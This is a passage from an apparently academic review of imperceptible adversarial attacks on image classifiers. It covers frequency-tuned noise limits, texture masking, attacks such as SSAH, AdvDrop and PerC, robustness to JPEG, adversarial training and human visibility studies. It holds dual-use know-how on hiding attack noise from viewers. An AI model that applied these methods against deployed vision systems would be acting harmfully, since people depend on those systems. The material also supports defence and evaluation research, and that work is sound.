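The limits equal the DCT thresholds that the Ahumada and Peterson formula gives for a viewer 60 centimetres from a screen with 33 pixels per degree. Deng and Karam describe them as twice the just noticeable difference, but their conversion from luminance to coefficients includes a factor of one half, which cancels the doubling. The table gives some of the limits, along with the largest coefficient that a limit of 10 levels per pixel would allow.

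| Pattern | Cycles per degree | Limit on the coefficient | Amplitude (levels) | Largest coefficient under the pixel limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the block | 0 | 34.6 | 4.3 | 80 |
| Coarsest stripes | 2.1 | 24.5 | 4.3 | 72 |
| Pattern with the lowest limit | 6.5 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 66 |
| Finest stripes | 14.4 | 25.2 | 4.5 | 72 |
| Finest diagonal pattern | 20.4 | 68.8 | 17.2 | 66 |

The frequency limits are ten times as strict as the pixel limit for the pattern at 6.5 cycles per degree, but slightly looser for the finest pattern.

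Deng and Karam group the 64 patterns into 10 low, 44 middle and 10 high frequencies. They compare their attack with the original universal attack, which limits the change in each pixel to 10 levels. The fooling rate is the share of 50,000 ImageNet photographs whose label changes. The last column gives the root-mean-square change if all the noise were at its limit.

| Noise | Fooling rate, ResNet-50 | Fooling rate, Inception-v3 | Largest possible change (levels) |
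|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel limit of 10 | 84.2% | 55.1% | 10 |
| Middle frequencies | 84.9% | 60.9% | 13.7 |
| Middle and high frequencies | 91.7% | 71.3% | 22.5 |
| All frequencies | 93.6% | 82.7% | 23.5 |

The frequency-tuned attack is clearly stronger, but it can also add more than twice as much noise. Many of the high-frequency coefficients stay below their limits, so the real difference in noise is smaller than the last column suggests, though it could still explain part of the gain.

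Deng and Karam judged visibility from example images, without a viewing test. They found that the noise with only middle and high frequencies was nearly imperceptible, while the noise with all frequencies was about as visible as the original attack's.

The coarse patterns are probably the problem, because the limit on the block average lets neighbouring blocks rise and fall by 4.3 levels. On the reference display, a checkerboard of such blocks has about 15 times its threshold contrast. The limits are also too loose for ordinary screens because Deng and Karam assume that luminance rises in proportion to code value. At mid-grey on the reference display, a one-level step produces 1.9 times as much contrast as they assume.

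Deng and Karam corrected the coarse end in their later attack on networks that recognise materials and textures. For one large collection of material photographs, they multiply each just noticeable difference by

3 / (1 + e^(4 − f))

where f is the fineness in cycles per degree. The multiplier is close to 3 for fine patterns and 0.05 for the block average, which can now change by only 0.1 levels instead of 4.3.

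This barely weakened the attack. Its fooling rate on that collection, averaged over four networks, was 94.0%, compared with 94.4% for a similar attack with a pixel limit of 10. On four of the other five collections, its average rate was higher than the pixel-limited attack's. In a test with one network and one collection, lowering the cut-off below 4 cycles per degree, which lets in more coarse noise, hardly raised the fooling rate.

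Attacks made for a single image can also work with fine patterns alone. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) restricted PGD to low or high frequencies at an ε of 8/255 and attacked a vision-language model on 400 samples. The success rate was 79% with low frequencies and 82% with high ones. An attacker can therefore avoid the coarse patterns that people see best with little loss of effectiveness.

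An attack that makes a perturbation for one image can set the noise limits from that image's own coefficients. Wang and colleagues' frequency-domain attack multiplies the contrast sensitivity threshold for each pattern by a masking factor for the block, so it allows more noise in a busy block than in a plain one. It computes each coefficient's gradient from the pixel gradients, using a substitute network when the target's gradients are unavailable. At comparable image quality, it raised the average success rate by more than 10% over the attacks it was built on. Wang and colleagues also found that its images generally looked better than those from their pixel-domain version.

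### Leaving the coarse image intact

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, use a penalty instead of 64 limits. Their attack, SSAH, makes simplified copies of the original and altered images by replacing each 2-by-2 square of pixels with its average. It then adds up the differences between the two copies and tries to keep the total small.

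Raising two diagonally opposite pixels of a two-by-two square by 8 levels and lowering the other two by 8 adds nothing to the penalty, because the average stays the same. Raising all four by one level adds 4. On the reference display, the penalty mainly limits changes coarser than about 9 cycles per degree, which include all the patterns people see best.

The rest of the attack targets the network's internal description of the image instead of its label, so the attacker doesn't need to know which categories the network was trained on. The attack makes the altered image's description less like the original's and more like that of the most dissimilar image in the same batch.

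With the penalty, the noise gathered on edges and complex textures, while without it some noise fell on smooth backgrounds. But the same noise receives the same penalty on sky as on gravel, because averaging is linear and the difference between the two simplified copies therefore depends only on the noise. Any preference for texture must come from the network's response to fine detail.

On ImageNet, the penalty cut the coarse part of the noise from 45% of the noise's energy to 3%. In random pixel noise, the coarse part holds 25% of the energy. The attack's success rate hardly changed, falling from 98.6% to 98.0%.

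The benefit for viewers was probably smaller. Without the penalty, the coarse part of the noise had a root-mean-square size of about 0.7 levels. If it was spread evenly over the image and over the frequencies, it was less than a third of the threshold on plain mid-grey in every frequency range. The penalty would matter more if the noise were concentrated in one spot or if the attack needed stronger noise.

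### Removing detail instead of adding noise

*AdvDrop* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) fools networks by rounding away parts of the image, much as JPEG compression does. The attack divides each DCT coefficient by a step size q, rounds the result to a whole number and multiplies by q again. Its step sizes are chosen to mislead the network rather than to save space, as they are in JPEG.

All the step sizes start at 1. The attack then repeatedly raises or lowers each by 1, depending on which direction makes the right label less likely, up to a fixed maximum. Rounding has no useful gradient, because a small change in q usually either leaves the result unchanged or makes it jump. Duan and colleagues therefore replace the rounding steps with smooth curves, which they sharpen as the attack proceeds.

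With a step size of 20, a coefficient of 7 becomes 0 and that detail disappears. A coefficient of 13 becomes 20, so rounding can also strengthen detail. In a perfectly flat block, rounding can change only the average, because the other 63 coefficients are already zero. The attack therefore keeps grain off plain areas without a texture map.

Rounding a block's average brightness can still cause visible damage. With a step size of 20, the average moves in jumps of 2.5 levels. With a step size of 100, it moves in jumps of 12.5, which would turn a smooth sunset into visible bands.

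Removing a detail should be fairly hard to see. Under Watson's masking formula, deleting a coefficient that is ten times its unmasked threshold produces an error only twice the masked threshold.

AdvDrop changed the labels of 98.6% of 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a maximum step size of 20, and all of them with a maximum of 100. When it had to produce a particular wrong label, it succeeded on 97.2% at the lower setting and nearly 100% at the higher one. At the higher setting, the image files shrank by 36% on average, and the loss of detail was easier to see. Duan and colleagues found that AdvDrop's images had better LPIPS scores than PGD's.

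### Measuring the change as a colour difference

In *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (2019), Zhao, Liu and Larson keep the noise in pixels but measure it with CIEDE2000, a colour-difference formula that manufacturers use to check displays and prints. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), people generally can't see a difference below 1, need to look closely to see one between 1 and 2, and see one between 2 and 10 at a glance.

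The first attack, PerC-C&W, replaces the L2 norm in Carlini and Wagner's attack with the colour distance. The second, PerC-AL, alternates between changing the image to fool the network and, once that works, changing it to reduce the colour distance.

Zhao, Liu and Larson's supplementary material (2020) compares PerC-C&W with the original attack. Both always succeeded. With the longest search, PerC-C&W changed the code values more than the original did, with a largest change of 6.6 levels instead of 3.7 and an L2 norm of 0.56 instead of 0.41, but its total colour distance was smaller, at 33 instead of 54.

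The CIEDE2000 colour-difference formula describes large, even patches of colour, so whether a lower score makes noise less visible depends on how fine the noise is. With the standard sRGB conversion, raising a mid-grey pixel by 8 levels in all three channels gives a difference of about 3. Raising only the blue channel by 8 levels gives about 4.5, because the pixel turns slightly blue, so grey noise is better hidden than blue noise by this measure.

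The opposite is true for fine noise, because people see single-pixel changes in blue much less easily than equal changes in grey. The formula also doesn't account for masking, so it gives the same colour difference for a changed pixel in gravel as for one in the sky if both start with the same colour and change by the same amount.

### Comparing the attacks

Luo and colleagues ran several of these attacks against the same ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. Their published L2 norms seem to be squared, because the figure for PGD is 55 and an ε of 8/255 limits the norm to 12.2 on an image 224 pixels wide. The table converts the norms to root-mean-square changes on that assumption, and the total colour distances to averages per pixel.

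| Attack | Success | Average largest change (levels) | Root-mean-square change (levels) | Coarse part (levels) | Colour difference | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.98% | 8 | 4.9 | 2.7 | | 45.5 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 99.3% | 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| AdvDrop | 99.8% | 15 | 2.5 | 1.6 | | 11.3 |
| PerC-AL | 98.8% | 31 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 11.6 |
| SSAH | 98.0% | 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.9 |

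PerC-AL and SSAH each do best on the measure they were designed to reduce. PerC-AL has the smallest colour difference even though its largest changes average 31 levels, and SSAH has the smallest coarse part. All three colour differences are below 1, so CIEDE2000 can't show that one of these attacks looks better than another.

FID compares a neural network's responses to the clean and altered images, and a lower score means a closer match. SSAH has by far the lowest FID here, but it is doubtful that FID reflects what people see. Carlini and Wagner's noise is slightly smaller than SSAH's, yet its FID is three times as high. Noise designed to disturb one network may well also disturb the network used to calculate FID.

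An undefended network is also easy to fool. Noise with a root-mean-square size of about one level would be hard to see on most backgrounds, wherever the attack put it. Networks trained on attacked images take stronger noise to fool and respond mainly to coarse patterns, which makes them a harder test for SSAH. Luo and colleagues used SSAH to reduce one such network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85% to about 79%, while AdvDrop and PerC-AL each reduced it by less than one percentage point. *DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) also reports that attacks designed around perception often do poorly against such networks.

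### When the viewer moves closer

How fine noise looks depends on the viewing distance. If a viewer of Deng and Karam's screen leans in from 60 to 30 centimetres, or enlarges the image to twice its size, every pattern has half as many cycles per degree. By the formula that set the limits, the finest stripes at their limit are then at 3 times their threshold, and the finest diagonal pattern is at more than 5 times its threshold.

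The noise gradually becomes harder to see as the viewer moves back. People can resolve high-contrast patterns up to about 94 pixels per degree, so a viewer would have to sit 1.7 metres from this screen before single-pixel noise became invisible at every contrast.

SSAH's noise is further below the visibility threshold because it is so weak. But if it were spread evenly and changed all three colour channels together, enlarging the image four times would bring it roughly to the threshold on plain mid-grey.

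### What survives compression

JPEG rounds fine patterns more coarsely because people see such patterns poorly. Noise that is hard to see because it is fine is therefore at particular risk of being removed when someone saves the image again as a JPEG or a website compresses it.

On a flat grey block, JPEG removes a noise coefficient if it is smaller than half its rounding step. With the standard JPEG table for brightness at quality 50, only 13 of Deng and Karam's 64 limits are large enough for the noise to survive. Among the 44 middle frequencies, which contributed most to their attack, only 2 are large enough. At quality 90, the steps are about a fifth as large, and all 64 patterns survive at their limits.

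SSAH's noise is much weaker, so most of it would vanish from plain areas even at JPEG quality 90. The effect in textured areas is harder to predict, because weak noise can push an existing coefficient to the next rounding step. Luo and colleagues found that their images withstood a reduction in the number of possible code values, but this reduction doesn't target fine patterns as JPEG does.

Filtering experiments confirm that fine adversarial noise is fragile. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) progressively removed fine detail from images and measured changes in the internal descriptions produced by CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. The descriptions of clean images and images with ordinary random noise stayed stable, but those of attacked images changed abruptly once the middle and high frequencies were gone. The paper bases a defence on this difference.

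JPEG compression can also weaken fine blue noise. JPEG files commonly store colour at half the resolution of brightness, so compression averages the colour of neighbouring pixels. This halves the colour variation of independent pixel noise before any rounding. Coarser blue noise survives better but is easier to see.

AdvDrop avoids much of this problem because compression can't restore detail that the attack has deleted. Duan and colleagues found that defences including JPEG compression and denoising were less effective against AdvDrop than against attacks that add noise.

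Attackers can make their noise coarse, as in *Latent Transfer Attack*, so that more of it survives JPEG compression, which rounds coarse patterns in smaller steps. But these patterns are also the hardest to hide on a clear sky.

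## Does noise hidden in texture still fool the network, and at what cost?

An attacker who keeps noise off the sky gives up every pixel there, so the rest of the image has to change more. A linear model gives a rough idea of how much more. For small changes, the network's error rises by about Σ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the rise from brightening pixel i by one level and δᵢ is the change to that pixel. If pixel i may change by at most εᵢ levels, the attacker does best to use the whole limit in whichever direction helps. The total is then

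gain = Σ |gᵢ| × εᵢ

Suppose half of an image is flat, half is textured, and |g| averages 1 in each half. The table compares several ways of setting the limits, all in levels.

| Limit on the flat half | Limit on the textured half | Average gain per pixel | Root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 5.7 |
| 0 | 16 | 8 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 | 11.7 |

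An attacker who leaves the flat half of the image untouched loses half the gain and must double the limit on the textured half to recover it. A limit of 4 on the flat half and 16 on the textured half gains 25% more than a uniform limit of 8, with half as much noise on the flat half. For an attacker who has to stay hidden, the better comparison is a uniform limit of 4, since that is roughly what a flat area can hide. The split limits gain 2.5 times as much as a uniform 4.

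The result depends on how much of the gradient is in the textured part of the image. If that part holds a share a of the total |g|, limits of 4 on smooth areas and 16 on texture give a gain of 4 + 12a, which exceeds the gain of 8 from a uniform limit of 8 only when a is above one third. For a small textured object on a plain wall, with a at 0.2, the gain is 6.4, so the attacker does worse than with the uniform limit.

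The model is least reliable for large changes. By the time a pixel has moved 16 levels, its gradient may have shrunk or changed sign, which is why iterative attacks keep recalculating it. Pixels near black or white also have little range left in one direction.

### What attackers lose in practice

*AdvJND* uses a map that only reduces the noise below ε, so it shows how much an attack weakens when the attacker removes noise from smooth areas and adds none elsewhere. At an ε of 51 levels, Zhang and colleagues found that a network classified 43.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly after a uniform one-step attack and 58.5% after one shaped by the map. With iterative attacks the figures were 1.3% and 2.4%, so repeated steps recovered nearly all the lost strength.

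Pictures of clothes on plain backgrounds were harder to attack this way. Accuracy under the iterative attack rose from 5.7% to 16.6%, as the linear model would predict for images with little texture. On CIFAR-10, the map made almost no difference, but both one-step attacks had already reduced accuracy to about 9%, below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten categories.

An ε of 51 levels is very large, and the gap between the iterative attacks was wider at smaller values. An attacker who cares about appearance would compare attacks that look equally clean rather than attacks with equal ε. Zhang and colleagues judged shaped noise at 51 levels about as clean as uniform noise at 2.6 levels, and the shaped noise fooled the network more often.

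Le, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Adversarial Examples for Location Privacy Protection*, compared textured and smooth regions directly. They wanted to stop automatic systems from recognising where photographs were taken. They attacked three networks at once, using 5,000 photographs that all three had classified correctly and a noise limit of 0.03, or 7.7 levels. A photograph counted as protected if the right answer dropped out of the network's top five guesses.

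Noise in the textured regions left the images with an SSIM of 99% but protected fewer than 60% of them. Noise in the remaining regions protected about 80%.

This result may reflect how little of each image the textured regions covered, rather than a problem with hiding noise in texture. Changing fewer pixels would raise SSIM and lower protection whatever those pixels showed. Another test by Le and colleagues, which chose regions by how much each contributed to the networks' answers, suggests how much area matters. Regions that mattered to all three networks covered about 25% of the pixels and gave a protection rate of about 60%. Regions that mattered to at least one network covered about 50% and gave more than 80%. Covering the whole image added only 4 percentage points.

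Le and colleagues also used the same limit on pixel changes everywhere, so they measured what an attacker loses by avoiding smooth areas but did not test the larger changes that texture can hide. If the gradient were spread evenly, noise on a quarter of the pixels would need a limit of about 31 levels to have the same effect as noise on every pixel with a limit of 7.7. Most textures cannot hide changes that large, though Göpfert and colleagues' localised attacks did not need more total change when they covered less of the image.

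Le and colleagues recommend adding noise to smooth regions, because people pay little attention to sky, sea and ground. That may be true of someone viewing a landmark, but it is poor advice for hiding noise from anyone looking for it. The study did not include a viewing test.

Not knowing the target network reduced protection far more than the choice of region did. Against a fourth network not used in the attack, noise in the smooth regions protected only 18% of the photographs, and noise in the regions important to the networks protected 20%. Random noise protected 2.6%.

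### Do networks have masking too?

So far we have assumed, in the linear model, that a network responds as strongly to a change in gravel as to the same change in sky. If networks had masking like people's, the texture that hides noise from a viewer would also weaken the noise's effect on the network.

Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?*, tested this on 45 image encoders, the parts of networks that turn a picture into a list of internal signals. They gave each encoder a mask alone, then the same mask with a small striped target added, and measured the angle between the two resulting lists. The mask was either stripes matching the target's or random noise.

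If an encoder has human-like masking, a target at the human threshold should produce the same angle on every mask. Cai and colleagues varied the target from half to twice the human threshold and calculated how well the angle followed the ratio of target to threshold across all masks. A score of 1 means the angle always rises with this ratio, whatever the mask.

| Encoder | Striped mask | Noise mask |
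|---|---|---|
| None (raw pixels) | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| DINOv2, eight versions | 0.72 to 0.95 | 0.80 to 0.98 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, trained by OpenAI | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, trained on the LAION-2B collection | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| SAM, three versions | 0.40 to 0.41 | 0.38 to 0.51 |
| ColorVideoVDP, a model of human vision | 0.74 | 0.76 |

DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images, matched human masking better than a program built to imitate human vision. SAM, which divides images into objects, did worse than raw pixels. The two CLIP encoders have the same design but very different scores, so their training must matter a lot.

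The similarity did not extend to plain backgrounds. When the task was to detect stripes of varying fineness on uniform grey, DINOv2 scored between 0.40 and 0.53, close to the 0.47 for raw pixels. Cai and colleagues suggest this is because the photographs used to train networks contain many patterns over other patterns, but few barely visible patterns on even surfaces.

A network built to resemble the visual system may not show human-like masking either. Vila-Tomás, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Turing Test for Artificial Nets devoted to model Human Vision*, ran ten checks on three such networks, including checks of how masking depends on the contrast, fineness and orientation of the mask. A model that imitates the retina and visual cortex stage by stage did best. A network trained to divide images into regions did worst, even though it included divisive normalisation, the usual explanation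 for masking in people.

DINOv2 may still be vulnerable to noise in gravel, because the test used simple stripes, whereas an attacker calculates the pattern that affects the network most. A busy background could weaken the response to nearly every pattern and still leave that one effective. The angle also combines all the internal signals, while a classifier's answer may depend on only a few.

Texture would still be useful to an attacker even if the network had human-like masking. Suppose the network is a quarter as sensitive in the textured half, so |g| is 1 on the flat half and 0.25 on the texture. Noise limited to 4 on the flat half and 16 on the texture then gains an average of 4 per pixel. This no longer beats a uniform limit of 8, which gains 5, but it still beats a uniform limit of 4, which gains 2.5.

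### Sensitivity to fine and coarse patterns

Networks also differ from people in which patterns they detect best. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) measured this by showing chatbots images of noise and asking, in 25 wordings, whether each image contained a pattern. The noise had a narrow range of fineness and was shown at many contrasts. The threshold was the contrast at which a model answered "yes" half the time.

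Across eight models, the correlation between the model's average sensitivity curve and the human curve ranged from 0.31 to 0.86. No model matched the human curve in both shape and height. Most were less sensitive than people to coarse patterns, and some were more sensitive to fine ones. These comparisons assume 64 pixels per degree, a value the experimenters chose because a network has no viewing distance.

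Some models' answers also depended strongly on the wording. A forced choice would have separated what a model can detect from how readily it answers "yes", as it does with people.

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues then added noise from one frequency range at a time to photographs from ten easily recognised categories, keeping the root-mean-square change the same for every range. For the two models they report, accuracy fell most when the noise was in the frequency range to which the model was most sensitive. They call this noise adversarial, but it was random, so an optimised attack could behave differently. The noise was also equally strong across the whole image, so the experiment did not test masking by texture.

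It does suggest that an attacker should look for a range of fineness that the network detects well and people detect poorly. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that such a range exists in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. They blurred test images before giving them to a CLIP network, then compared its mistakes with those of people who had seen the sharp versions for a fifth of a second. They scored agreement as 0 if the two made mistakes on the same images no more often than chance, and 1 if they always did. Agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.37 with a blur of 2.5 pixels (the standard deviation of the Gaussian filter).

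A blur that strong almost erases stripes one or two pixels wide. The network's mistakes became more like people's once it lost this detail, so it had presumably been relying on fine patterns that people barely use at a glance. Wolff and colleagues also found that the best blur roughly matches the human contrast sensitivity function for such short exposures.

Blurring would also remove most pixel-scale adversarial noise. But an attacker who knows about the blur can include it when calculating the gradient, which should push the noise towards coarser patterns. The defender might still benefit, because people see those patterns more easily.

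### What a limit of 8/255 covers

Adversarial training usually caps the noise at 8/255 at every pixel, and tests of the trained network use the same cap. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) defines robust accuracy as the probability that a network labels an image correctly and keeps that label under every change in a permitted set. Robust accuracy therefore doesn't measure how the network handles changes outside that set.

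A change of 20 levels in gravel exceeds the 8/255 limit used to test the network. On the strongest textures people may well miss such a change, so an attack can exceed the limit and still be invisible. The network might withstand it, but robust accuracy at 8/255 doesn't guarantee that.

Raising the limit to 20 levels everywhere would cover noise hidden in gravel. It would also train the network to resist 20-level noise on clear sky, which anyone could see, and adversarial training already lowers accuracy on clean images. Setting a separate limit for each pixel avoids training against such visible noise. A defender could take these limits from a JND map, as Fernandez and colleagues do when they mark images, though any errors in the map would carry over to the limits.

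*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* limits LPIPS instead. For a small change δ, the internal responses that LPIPS compares shift by about Jδ, where J describes how strongly each one depends on each pixel. The step that raises the error most for a fixed shift is proportional to

(JᵀJ)⁻¹ g

If each response depended on a single pixel, this would reduce to gᵢ / Jᵢ². A pixel to which LPIPS is half as sensitive would then change four times as much for the same gradient. The limit therefore adapts to the image without a separate texture map, provided LPIPS is less sensitive in textured areas.

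Training against LPIPS-limited attacks worked much better than ordinary adversarial training when the type of attack was unknown. The paper tested networks on 100 ImageNet categories with five attacks: L-infinity noise, L2 noise, small shifts in the positions of pixels, recolouring and changes to JPEG coefficients. A network trained against L-infinity noise classified only 0.5% of images correctly under all five. Training against L2 noise raised this to 12.3%, and training against LPIPS-limited attacks, which used none of the five, raised it to 32.5%.

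None of the five attacks deliberately put larger changes in texture, so the result is only indirect evidence about changes of 20 levels in gravel. An accuracy of 32.5% also means that the network still misclassified most images under attack. The paper's strongest attack, which stays within an LPIPS limit, reduced the accuracy of the most robust network tested to 2.4%.

Muthukumar and colleagues object that every neural measure of perceptual distance is itself open to adversarial attack. An attacker might find a change that people can't see but that gets a high LPIPS score. Such a change would lie outside the limit used in training, so the defender would still face the original problem of invisible changes that can fool the network.

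### Limits based on what would change the label

The alternative that Muthukumar and colleagues propose ignores visibility. For a photograph x, they draw a direction u from x towards training images of other categories and measure how far a change δ moves the photograph along each one:

threat = the largest value of ⟨δ, u⟩ / d(x, u), or zero if all are negative

Here ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance that δ covers in the direction u, and d is the distance in that direction at which the correct label would change. Random noise has little in common with the difference between two photographs, so even strong noise has a low threat. In one example, a photograph still showed a rose hip after noise, blur or a change of saturation had altered at least one pixel by 240 levels, but not after an equally large change towards another category.

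This is why a single L-infinity limit can be too wide and too narrow at once. A limit large enough to include the harmless blur also includes changes that turn the rose hip into something else, and a network that kept its original answer after those changes would be wrong.

A limit on threat would cover strong noise in gravel, but also the same noise on sky. The network would have to keep its answer whenever the right label stays the same, even when people can see the change. Muthukumar and colleagues use the threat measure to test existing networks that were trained to resist attacks. A defender can also weight the measure by region.

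### Training that leaves important regions clean

Redgrave and Czajka also vary the training noise by region, but to regain some of the accuracy on clean images that adversarial training reduces. They remove all the noise from the regions that matter most for recognising the object, so that the network can still learn from their delicate details. People mark these regions by hand, or a trained network identifies them as the smallest set of code values that accounts for at least half the total gradient.

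The table compares this method with standard adversarial training. In the tests, the attacker could change every pixel.

| Images and network | Clean images, standard | Clean images, regions spared | Attack at 8/255, standard | Attack at 8/255, regions spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 74.4% | 82.3% | 28.4% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | 83.9% | 86.1% | 45.5% | 36.5% |
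| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 54.0% | 59.0% | 14.8% | 11.8% |
| Birds, DenseNet-121, regions marked by people | 37.4% | 58.3% | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| Birds, DenseNet-121, regions from a network | 37.4% | 63.3% | 5.7% | 1.7% |

Accuracy on clean images rose every time, by as much as 26 percentage points on the birds, but resistance to the strongest attack fell in three of the five comparisons. The method did better at 2/255, where accuracy on the birds rose from 25.0% to 40.0% with hand-marked regions and to 36.7% with the network's regions.

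Much of the benefit may come from training with less noise, wherever it is, rather than from the choice of region. An earlier method, PART, reduces the noise outside the important regions instead of inside them. With the smaller network on CIFAR-10, it reached 80.0% on clean images and 34.9% at 8/255, almost the same as sparing the important regions. Friendly adversarial training uses no map, only noise that is just strong enough to fool the network. On the birds it scored 60.7% and 7.8%, both better than the results with hand-marked regions.

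The method also leaves a gap for noise hidden in texture. Its training keeps the important region of the image clean, but in a bird photograph that region is mostly feathers, which can hide far more noise than the blurred background. Redgrave and Czajka give priority to small ε because most people in their survey noticed the larger values. That argument holds for the uniform noise they tested, but an attacker who changes the feathers by 20 levels and the background by 2 could avoid notice with changes much larger than the training was meant to resist.

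## Do people miss the noise where the theory says they should?

Göpfert and colleagues ran the most direct test. They attacked 80 ImageNet photographs twice, once with uniform noise and once with noise only in busy areas, meaning those with high local entropy. Their 35 participants saw each original paired with itself, with the uniform-noise version and with the busy-area version. The 240 pairs appeared in random order for five seconds each, and participants said whether the two images were identical or different.

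As masking predicts, participants called a pair identical far more often when the noise lay in busy areas. The difference has a Cohen's d of about 2.29, meaning that the two average rates are 2.29 standard deviations apart, measured by how much participants differed from one another. (Cohen's d is unrelated to the d′ of signal detection theory.)

On average, participants called the pairs with uniform noise identical less than half the time, and the pairs with noise in busy areas identical more than half the time. By convention, noise is at the detection threshold when people see it about half the time, so the same attack was above the threshold when its noise was uniform and below it when its noise was confined to busy areas.

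### Harder to see, but still visible

Göpfert and colleagues go further and conclude that people don't perceive images with noise in busy areas as different from the originals, but one of their tests contradicts this. Participants almost always recognised identical pairs as identical, but they called pairs with noise in busy areas identical significantly less often.

The published p-values allow a rough estimate of how often people still noticed the noise. The average rate of "identical" answers was about 1.5 standard deviations below 50% for uniform noise and about 0.8 above it for noise in busy areas. A rate can't be negative, so one standard deviation is at most 33 percentage points, and the average for noise in busy areas is at most about 76%. Participants must therefore have noticed this noise in roughly a quarter to a half of the pairs. The estimate assumes that answers varied about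 equally in both conditions, which agrees with the published d, since 1.5 and 0.8 add up to 2.3.

Even if that test had found no significant difference, the noise could still have been visible, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. Fazlija and colleagues recommend an equivalence test instead. An attack passes only if the test shows that ratings of altered and untouched images differ by less than a tolerance set in advance. In their study of 346 people, none of the six attacks passed, but those attacks recoloured or redrew images instead of adding limited noise.

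### What the comparison can't separate

Göpfert and colleagues matched the two attacks by the network's confidence in the wrong label, not by the size of the noise or the number of changed pixels. Their experiment therefore shows which of two equally effective attacks people notice less.

The experiment is less useful for isolating the effect of texture. The attack on busy areas left part of each picture untouched, so viewers had fewer places to find noise. But it probably had to change the other pixels more, which should have made the noise there easier to see. The experiment had no version that confined the noise to randomly chosen areas, so it can't separate these effects from masking.

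Göpfert and colleagues report that their method left some artifacts around pronounced edges, though these were comparatively hard to see. These visible artifacts fit the measured thresholds, since an outline can raise local entropy but hides much less noise than a texture does.

They think noise in busy areas stays hidden because it doesn't change where people look, and they say their study confirmed this. But the study recorded only participants' answers, and masking could explain those answers without any change in where people looked.

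Le and colleagues assume the opposite, that viewers look at the textured main subject and so find noise there. The results of Göpfert and colleagues count against this, at least for people comparing two images.

### Detection at different values of ε

Most other visibility studies spread the noise over the whole image and measure how strong it must be before people notice it. In the bird survey by Redgrave and Czajka, people almost always missed noise at 1/255, but most answers were right from 4/255 upwards.

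These results are close to the 2 to 4 levels that Chandler and colleagues' thresholds imply for a nearly flat patch. Bird photographs often contain such patches because the background is blurred.

*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* tested much weaker noise, designed to change the responses of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. Fifty people tried to spot the noise in pairs of images shown for a tenth of a second each. The two images were identical in half of the pairs, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. With the weakest noise, people were right 51% of the time.

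That noise had an L2 norm of 1, with code values scaled from 0 to 1. By the paper's conversion, an L-infinity limit of 32/255 corresponds to an L2 norm of 48.7, so noise with a norm of 1, spread evenly, changes each code value by only about 0.66 levels. Random pixel noise that weak would be well below threshold even on plain grey, so the result provides little evidence about texture. A change with the same norm could also move a single black pixel more than halfway to white, which people could easily see on a plain background.

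Researchers who judge visibility by eye can set much higher limits. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) reports that FGSM noise becomes visible at about 15, based on a series of example images. If that figure is in code values, it is nearly four times the level at which most answers in the bird survey were right. For an attack that concentrates noise on the main object, the paper puts the limit at 100 for the largest change to any pixel. Concentrated noise can have a few very large changes and many small ones, so the largest change is a poor guide to how visible the whole pattern is.

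### Why hit rates need false-alarm rates

In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, participants flagged only 42% of the images perturbed at 16/255. But the average participant flagged about 11 images, and nearly all of those were perturbed. Someone flagging images at random would have been right half the time.

Rearranging the formula for d′ gives the hit rate that people with the same sensitivity would have if they were more or less cautious:

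hit rate = Φ(d′ + z(false-alarm rate))

where Φ reverses z and turns standard deviations back into a proportion. The table keeps d′ at the study's values, 0.88 at 8/255 and 1.85 at 16/255, and changes only how often people wrongly flag clean images.

| Clean images flagged | Perturbed images flagged at 8/255 | Perturbed images flagged at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12% | 42% |
| 6.9% | 27% | 64% |
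| 20% | 52% | 84% |
| 50% | 81% | 97% |

At 8/255, people who see the noise equally well could have a hit rate of 12% or 81% on the same images, depending on how willing they are to flag an image. The published hit rates also understate how much easier the noise became to see at 16/255, because participants flagged only 2% of clean images at that level, compared with 6.9% at 8/255. If they had been as willing to flag images as they were at 8/255, they would have caught about 64% of the perturbed ones instead of 42%.

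A greater willingness to say "perturbed" does not seem to explain why people did so much better in the bird survey. According to the table, people with a d′ of 0.88 would flag 81% of the images at 8/255 if they also flagged half of the clean ones. But the survey's participants can't have flagged clean images that often, because they almost always missed noise at 1/255. A clean image should not look more perturbed than one with faint noise, so the hit rate at 1/255 is a rough upper limit on the false-alarm rate.

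If both rates were 20%, a hit rate of 80% at 8/255 would give a d′ of about 1.7, twice that of the other study at the same ε. Most of the difference therefore seems to be real. The bird survey's easier design, the different pictures and the different attacks may each explain part of it.

### Equal norms, unequal visibility

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), participants started with a clean photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen the noise step by step, stopping when it became just noticeable. They could step back to the original. Of 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks.

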